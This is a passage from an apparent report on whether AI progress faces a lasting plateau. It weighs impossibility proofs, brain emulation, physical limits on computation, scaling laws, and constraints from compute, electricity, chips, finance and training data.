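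*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the second step. The engineer's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof gives it data that can follow any pattern a computer can generate efficiently, including cryptographically scrambled ones. A method could fail on those patterns and still do well on human behaviour, which is full of regularities. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

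He shows how flawed the proof is by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same proof would show that no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, although a neural network did this well in 2012. It would even show that no machine could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. Some problems in a hard class are easy, so van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning human behaviour is not one of them.

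Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It could instead rely on some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, such as the output of a person encrypting messages with a secret key, but no one expects a machine to guess a secret key, so its failure would mean little. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design suited images, and some design may suit human behaviour, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that one does.

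His objection defeats the theorem as a claim about AI. Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not rule out a dangerous system, because it concerns behaving like a person. The best chess programs beat every human, often with moves no human would choose, and a dangerous system could be just as unlike people.

### The brain as a working example

Every child learns to behave like a human from a limited number of examples. Evolution has given the child's brain a strong inductive bias for this learning, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. So no law of physics forbids human-level intelligence in a physical system of modest size. Anyone who claims that machines cannot have it must name something in the brain that people could never build.

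Chalmers uses this to argue that people will build human-level AI unless something like a disaster or a ban prevents them. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The emulation would then be as intelligent as the original.

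Critics have disputed each of these claims. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a perfect emulation might have no understanding or mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence through behaviour. That definition suits this report because a machine without a mind could still run an attack.

A more serious reply is that a non-physical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could reproduce. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for such a mind, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

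He also argues that because blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker than the one from emulation because evolution may have needed enormous luck. Any species able to ask the question must have evolved intelligence, however rarely that happens. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The argument from emulation avoids the problem because the brain already exists and people can study it.

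Neither argument gives a date. In 2010 Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

### How far copying the brain has come

Brain emulation is a fallback if every other method fails, and it is a long way off. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Four decades later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does, because the map leaves out how strong each connection is, how chemical signals alter it and how it changes with experience.

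Mapping has advanced much faster than simulation. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A team led by Philip Shiu used the map to build a simplified simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In the same year, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex and needed 1.4 million gigabytes to store the images. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so images at the same resolution would fill roughly 1.7 trillion gigabytes. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

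These are obstacles of scale and measurement. They could easily last for decades, which weakens the case that emulation will bring human-level AI soon. But a technical plateau has to last a few thousand years, so anyone who defends the idea must assume that nobody overcomes these obstacles in that time.

Chalmers notes that brain emulation may not lead beyond the human level, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But owners could make many copies of a working emulation and run them on faster hardware, which would produce both of the dangers that don't depend on superior thought. He expects emulated people to keep broadly human values, which might make them safer than other AI. That would be a reason to hope for the alignment story, but the technical plateau would already have failed.

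### What physics allows

Physics does set limits on computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device running on 20 watts, as the brain does, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

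Estimates of how much the brain computes vary widely. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second as a plausible range, and judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough with the right software. Simulating the biology would take far more computation. In their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate that it would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second to reproduce the firing of neurons and about 10²² to reproduce their electrical behaviour in detail.

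To compare these figures with chips, one has to know how many bits each operation erases. For ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 is a reasonable round number. Reliable components also need a safety margin above Landauer's minimum, and 100 *kT* per bit is a common rule of thumb. On those assumptions, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take:

| Device | Power needed |
|---|---|
| Ideal machine at Landauer's limit | 0.003 watts |
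| Machine with the safety margin | 0.4 watts |
| Human brain, if it performs 10¹⁵ | 20 watts |
| Nvidia B200 chip (2024) | about 400 watts |
| Nvidia H100 chip (2022) | about 700 watts |

The two chips in the table use 20 to 35 times as much power as the brain for the same work, while a machine with the safety margin would use about a fiftieth as much as the brain. The brain's place in this ranking depends on its speed, which is uncertain. If it performs only 10¹³ operations a second, both chips are already more efficient than it is, and if it performs 10¹⁷, it is more efficient than even the machine with the safety margin. Landauer's limit can also be avoided in principle, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can work without erasing anything.

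Machines can make up for lower efficiency by using more power and space than the brain, which runs on 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Power stations can supply a single site with millions of times as much power, though whether the supply of chips can keep growing is a separate question. Signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second in nerves and about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre. It would be odd if physics happened to limit intelligence at just the human level. Chalmers makes the same point about evolution, which he thinks is unlikely to have recently reached an upper bound on intelligence.

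Spare hardware does not guarantee greater ability, because some tasks have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, however intelligent they are. The best human chess players were further from the ceiling than they seemed, and programs went far beyond them. Nobody knows whether persuading people or winning a war is more like noughts and crosses or chess. If those tasks have a ceiling near the human level, superintelligence would be less dangerous than Bostrom supposes, though large numbers of AIs would still be a danger.

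Finally, Chalmers considers whether greater intelligence might be possible but humans not clever enough to create it. A research programme might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse. He doubts this would stop progress for good, because researchers can change so many features of a design and can also switch to a very different one.

### How to test a claim of impossibility

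A ceiling on machine intelligence protects humanity only if it lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Landauer's limit is a real physical limit on computation, but it allows machines that compute far more than a brain, so it gives no protection.

An argument for a ceiling must also cover every method people might try. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent formal systems, and Dreyfus's argument applies only to written rules. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers any means of producing the AI, but the engineer in the problem they define receives only examples of behaviour. A team that scanned a brain would have other information, so the theorem would not show whether that team could succeed.

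Van Rooij and colleagues were right to look for a proof that covers every method, because it would support a permanent plateau more strongly than any evidence about chips or data. But the brain is a counterexample to any proof that covers every physical system, so a defender of the plateau would have to argue that brains contain something people can never reproduce. The main candidate at present is a non-physical mind that moves neurons.

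## Whether computing power will run out

Computers could physically do far more than a brain, but people have to build them and pay for the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020. No industry can keep that up for long. Anyone who expects a technical plateau can therefore argue that recent progress came from growth in compute that must soon end, and that progress will end with it.

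### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss changes with its inputs. They trained networks of the transformer design, which nearly all large language models use, with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as the other inputs were plentiful, the loss L followed a power law in each one:

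| Input | Formula | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights, N | L = (N₀ / N)^0.076 | about 9,100 times |
| Tokens of text, D | L = (D₀ / D)^0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, C | L = (C₀ / C)^0.050 | about 1 million times |

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens. The formula for compute assumes the developer divides it between a larger network and more text in the best proportion. Kaplan and colleagues thought most of the compute should go to the network, with N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. They saw no sign of the curve bending at the top of their range, though they noted it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

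Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer about the proportion. In their results the network and the text should grow equally, so that each doubles whenever compute quadruples. To test this they built a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the weights and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Their formula for the loss also has a floor:

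L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because no model can predict with certainty which of several suitable words a writer will choose.

Later researchers corrected both papers. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result by copying their training schedule. It traced the disagreement to choices such as how long the slow start to training lasts and how carefully researchers tune the training settings for each size of network. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found their margins of error much too narrow. Its own fit puts the floor at about 1.8.

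Developers have also stopped treating Chinchilla's proportion, about 20 tokens per weight, as a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this proportion gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on the same roughly 15 trillion tokens as the 405-billion-weight version, which is nearly 1,900 tokens for each of the smaller model's weights. The smaller model therefore took a lot of computing power to train for its size, but it takes little to run.

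The general form that has held up is a floor plus a power law, L = L∞ + A × C^−α, where L is the loss and C is the training compute. OpenAI fitted such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. In the same paper's survey of published exponents, nearly every study that leaves out the floor finds an exponent of about 0.05. No theory guarantees that the curve will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats it as a local empirical model because different ranges of scale can have different slopes.

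### What a millionfold increase buys

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 8.6 years, and the next halving would require another millionfold increase.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks most people have misread these curves. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) he points out that the graphs of Kaplan and colleagues look like steady progress only because both axes are logarithmic. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Computer scientists seldom see a power above 3 in such relationships, and Ord thinks they would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it needed grew this steeply. He describes the laws as proof of "poor but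 predictable scaling". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that developers had already achieved one millionfold increase, and that by a third halving "probably it's game over".

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, which is worse than Ord's figure. But halving the 0.25 above the floor would take a network 7.7 times as large and 11.9 times as much text, or about 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would take a little under three years.

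Nobody can tell from either figure when a model will become able to design a pathogen. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy to predict or a matter of chance. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a problem that takes reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9. The better model solves problems the earlier one failed, but the average loss falls by only ln(90) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.0045, which is less than 0.25% of Chinchilla's loss.

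Long tasks magnify small gains further. An AI agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will complete about 90 per cent of such tasks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that a relatively small improvement in performance might "unlock" a valuable or risky capability.

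Direct tests of ability can also show diminishing returns. CSET extrapolated the pass rate on one test and found that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80 per cent and a trillion-dollar model only 90. People had already exceeded both figures by using existing models more cleverly.

Returns look much better when measured by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that it grew at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's total research compute. Better algorithms also contributed to that growth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. But a tenfold increase in compute accompanied a roughly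 tenfold increase in task length, even though the loss fell only slowly.

Ord accepts that the real-world effects of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures. This matters for the plateau because the danger lies in the effects. His argument shows that the present method is expensive but leaves open whether dangerous ability costs more than people can pay.

### Electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI examined what people could physically build by the end of the decade. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by then, about 10,000 times GPT-4's and 400 times Grok 4's. The study estimated separately how large a run each constraint would allow:

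| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as chips wait for one another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint on the size of training runs. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations requires 5,000 times as much computation, but by 2030 chips should be about four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic should double that efficiency, and training should last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need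 roughly 200 times the power of Meta's cluster, or 6 gigawatts. American power stations can produce about 1,200 gigawatts, and the country's data centres together were using about 20 when the study appeared.

Data centers have grown faster than the study's forecast required. It expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In 2025 the institute extrapolated that the leading machine of June 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. To reach that from New Carlisle's level, the power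 record would have to nearly double every year.

The grid may not expand fast enough. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten, and new plants in the United States have waited five years on average for a connection. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building power stations beside their data centres or by spreading one training run over several regions.

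Cost is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20 per cent to the price of 2024's chips, and about 40 per cent by 2030, because a dollar's worth of chips will then draw twice as much power. Expanding beyond roughly 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort, but that would not stop a country willing to spend thirty years on it.

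### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million chips like the H100. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the supply, since several companies compete for the chips, so the world would have to make about 100 million. Its central forecast was that manufacturers could make that many.

The difficult steps come after the factory has made the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has to package each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and in 2024 memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. The tight supply has since raised prices. Memory made up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

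A model has to read its weights from memory every time it produces a token, so a memory shortage limits how many people can use a model before it limits how large a model a developer can train. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold. This will probably raise prices for the best models and move ordinary users to smaller ones.

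A longer-lasting problem is that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Training runs can outgrow this supply only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in about three years. After that, training could grow no faster than chip production unless developers ran fewer models for customers. This is the most concrete reason to expect a slowdown before 2030, and it applies even if AI progress meets no hard limit.

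### Money and time

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and under $1 billion a year to operate. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The technology companies that own most of the data centres have so far paid for them largely out of earnings. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. In June, Epoch AI found that spending by these four and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, any further growth depends on lenders and investors. In an August case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

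Money has to become a limit eventually. If capital spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of the world's current annual output. Investors would go that far only if AI were already doing a large part of the world's work. Ord sees a way this could happen. If each system earns enough to pay for the next, developers can continue until something other than money stops them.

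Investors could also lose patience much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy. A stall caused by investors pulling out would resemble the AI winters, when funding fell and later recovered.

Computing capacity takes time as well as money to build. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. New chip factories, power lines and large power stations take longer, so a developer who wants a much larger machine in 2032 depends on what others decide to build well before then. Such delays can hold AI back for a few years after any surge in demand, but they could not sustain a plateau for centuries.

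### Training by trial and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have relied less on enlarging the main stage of training and more on using compute for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and for inference. Inference is the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it, including any long reasoning before it answers.

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated the returns from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He then put the three uses of compute on one scale, using other researchers' estimates of how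 inference compares with the main stage of training:

- Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute in the main stage.
- An equal gain from inference takes about 1,000 times more.
- An equal gain from reinforcement learning takes about 1,000,000 times more.

Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it supplies so little information. In ordinary training, a model learns something from every token of text, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as ordinary training.

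Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had started with so little of it. Going from o1 to o3 took ten times more, which raised the total cost of training by perhaps 10 per cent. Further increases became expensive once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggests it did for Grok 4 in 2025. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord calculates that to gain an improvement the size of a full GPT generation this way, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five data centres and use five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that developers may have lost the ability to turn more training compute into more intelligence, and will have to rely on longer reasoning instead, which adds to the cost of every use.

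Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord and accepts that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning productive. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so the slopes come from a few points on an unknown scale. A better learning algorithm can also change the slope. In one published comparison, performance improved more than twice as steeply with a newer algorithm as with an older one, though at much smaller scales.

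Epoch AI also disputes that running costs will stay high. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models learn from the output of larger ones and learn to reason more concisely. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may partly reflect tests that overstate small models' ability, and that models below some size may never be able to do demanding work.

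A further objection is that costs rise partly because models are taking on longer tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. Redwood estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would charge, and that this share has not risen. If so, running costs could grow about thirtyfold relative to wages before the models stopped being cheaper than people.

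Ord is more convincing on reinforcement learning at a fixed level of technique, where nobody has shown more efficient scaling at the frontier. Epoch AI is more convincing on running costs, because it compares real models on the same problems. Ord dates the slowdown later than his calculations might suggest. In a February 2026 exchange with readers, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 and guessed that the boost AI gets from added compute would about halve. He also allowed that new ways of using compute might keep replacing those that stop producing gains, as happened with computer chips for decades. The fast progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute his forecast, and a slowdown in 2027 would not by itself be evidence for a plateau.

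### Better algorithms

Ord uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Actual compute grows fourfold a year, so effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the old methods, grows twelvefold. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes under six years. If actual compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would take about 12.6 years.

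Progress in algorithms also depends on computing power, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which compete with other uses for chips. Epoch AI reports that training, experiments and inference each account for roughly a third of AI's electricity demand. A halt in new hardware would therefore also limit the search for algorithms that could make up for it.

Some improvements also work only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested well-known changes to training on small models and found that most explained little of the total gain. Much more came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, especially the move to transformers from an older design, the LSTM. The benefit of switching from Kaplan and colleagues' proportions to Chinchilla's also grows with scale. A developer with only small machines would have gained little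 from either change and might never have noticed their value.

Ord had argued that algorithmic progress lowers only the starting cost, not the slope of the curve. The evidence about LSTMs counts against this, since changing the design changed the slope. He does think a larger change is possible. A child learns to think without reading an entire internet, so some much more efficient way of learning exists, and whoever found it could use all the data centres the industry has already built.

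Better algorithms quickly lower the price of a level of ability that models have already reached, but reaching a new level has usually taken a larger budget. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models on standard tests. They found the same rapid fall in the price of a fixed score, but also that much of the progress on advanced tests came from using more expensive models.

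### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues turned this dependence into a model. They let the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. They then assume that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. When compute grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the budget, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon.

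To test part of the model, they used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope for both families explained about 91 per cent of the variation. The line bent slightly at the top, but much of the bend disappeared when they adjusted for Llama's larger versions having trained on no more text than its small ones. The adjustment also raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent.

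They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a month with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to be made after growth slows.

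These dates depend on the assumption that compute is the only scarce input to research. If labour were the scarce input and AI systems could replace researchers, progress in algorithms could accelerate without new chips, but the model excludes that possibility. METR itself expected, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

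*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, is more pessimistic. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Another expansion as large as the one in the six or so years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If present methods have not produced dangerous systems by about 2030, such systems could take decades more to arrive. That delay would be valuable, but it is about a hundredth of the time a technical plateau would have to last.

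### Dettmers's argument from hardware

The forecasts so far assume that chips keep improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making models run efficiently, disputes this assumption in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He argues that people who predict AGI treat computation as an abstraction when it is a physical process.

He starts from the problem of moving data. A computer keeps most of its data in memory and has to bring them to the processor before it can do any arithmetic, a limit engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. Larger memories are slower and further away, so moving data takes a growing share of the time and energy. In his view, designers have already used the big improvements, such as less precise arithmetic and faster memory, and each works only once. Since AI needs exponentially more resources for steady gains, he expects scaling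 to become physically impractical within a few years.

The calculations in Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch support the point about memory. Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, takes up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs nearly a thousandth of a second to read all of it for each step of output, and when the rack has few users, its processors are idle for most of that time. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 also includes a one-time gain of the kind Dettmers describes, the doubling from 8-bit arithmetic.

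Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, answered him within days. Fu argues, according to the company's summary in *Research POV* (2025), that developers use current chips so badly that better software and design could deliver another tenfold gain. When the two debated in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, Fu added that the models people use to judge progress were trained on older machines than those now coming into use.

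Measurements partly support Fu. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real systems, the systems reached about 65 per cent of their theoretical speed in arithmetic and 30 per cent in moving data. Perfect software would therefore make arithmetic about one and a half times faster and data movement about three times faster. That is real room for improvement, but even a tenfold gain would equal less than a year and a half of growth at the recent pace.

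Dettmers may well be right about the next decade for today's kind of chip. But to prove the barrier is permanent, he would need to show that every other kind of hardware meets the same obstacle, and the brain seems not to. It stores what it knows in the same connections that do the processing, and it runs on 20 watts. Even if chips stopped improving, manufacturers would keep learning to make them more cheaply, and people could still buy more of them.

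### A slower climb or a ceiling

If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would still improve in the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, because the same machines would go on running experiments. They estimate that algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1, a value chosen here only for illustration, a freeze in compute would turn that exponential growth into a steady yearly addition. After a thousand years, algorithms would be about 1,250 times better than at the start, a gain that would have taken less than six years at the old rate. Progress would be far slower, but the equation sets no upper limit on it, and the plateau must last three thousand years.

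Compute has a true ceiling, though it is very high. A machine with the usual safety margin above Landauer's limit, running on 100 gigawatts for 100 days, would perform about 2 × 10³³ operations, four million times as many as went into Grok 4. Moving data would take a large share of the power, so a real machine would perform far fewer. No one can determine from scaling laws whether the best model such a machine could train would be dangerous.

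Even if compute stopped growing, the existing chips would keep running. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, each working as an agent. The argument from numbers made by Cappelen and colleagues requires only millions of human-level systems. If AI reached human level and the supply of new hardware then stopped, the existing hardware might already be enough to run that many.

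Plotting ability against effective compute instead of against time distinguishes a slowdown from a ceiling. If growth in compute slows, new models will arrive further apart in time but stay on the same line, and progress will return to its old pace when growth in compute does. If the line goes flat while compute is still growing, the method has reached its limit.

Early results from the Llama and Qwen models appeared to follow a line with at most a slight bend. But the largest of these models took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than a tenth of Grok 4's total, and developers now rarely publish the figures needed to extend the plot.

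## Whether training data will run out

A shortage of text could flatten that line even while compute keeps growing. By Hoffmann and colleagues' proportions, a fivefold increase in compute each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. Human writing grows far more slowly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the main stage of training, as the field knew it, would end because "we have but one internet". Tramel (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, quotes the remark in a lecture on synthetic data, which is training material that models generate.

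### How much text there is

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice forecast when training text will run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028.

The revised estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

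250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is junk, and they think developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of it without harming the model. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which they estimate multiplies the stock by up to five. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, which is their central estimate.

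The largest published training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The stock of text available for training is about 300 trillion tokens and grows by at most 10 per cent a year. At 2.4-fold a year, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80 per cent chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032. A training run on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training.

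The date when training text runs out depends little on the size of the stock, because use grows so fast. A stock ten times larger would delay exhaustion by only 2.6 years. Social platforms and messaging apps hold about a quadrillion tokens each, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of them would delay exhaustion by only a year and a half, and would seriously invade people's privacy. They also consider paying people to write. Ten million typists working eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

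The first forecast failed because it put the stock of good text at only 10 trillion tokens. It assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from books, papers and similar sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better, and that models could usefully train on the same text more than once. These findings raised the estimate about thirtyfold, without a matching increase in the amount of text people had written. The effective stock depends on technique, so a forecast that data will run out partly assumes that technique will not improve.

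Progress would not stop when the text ran out. A developer could keep the text fixed and enlarge the network, which Villalobos and colleagues think could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundred times more compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, with a network of matching size, would have a loss about 0.05 above the floor, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. Enlarging the network further could not bring that gap below 0.036. These figures are rough because the formula comes from much smaller models, but they suggest that the shortage would begin only after most of the removable error had gone. Nobody knows what a model that good at prediction could do.

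### What had happened by late 2026

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and from there the trend implies 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them synthetic, which matches the trend but is far short of 300 trillion. The leading American companies no longer publish such figures. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that developers had exhausted human knowledge "basically last year", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. That would be 2024, two years before the earliest date in the revised forecast.

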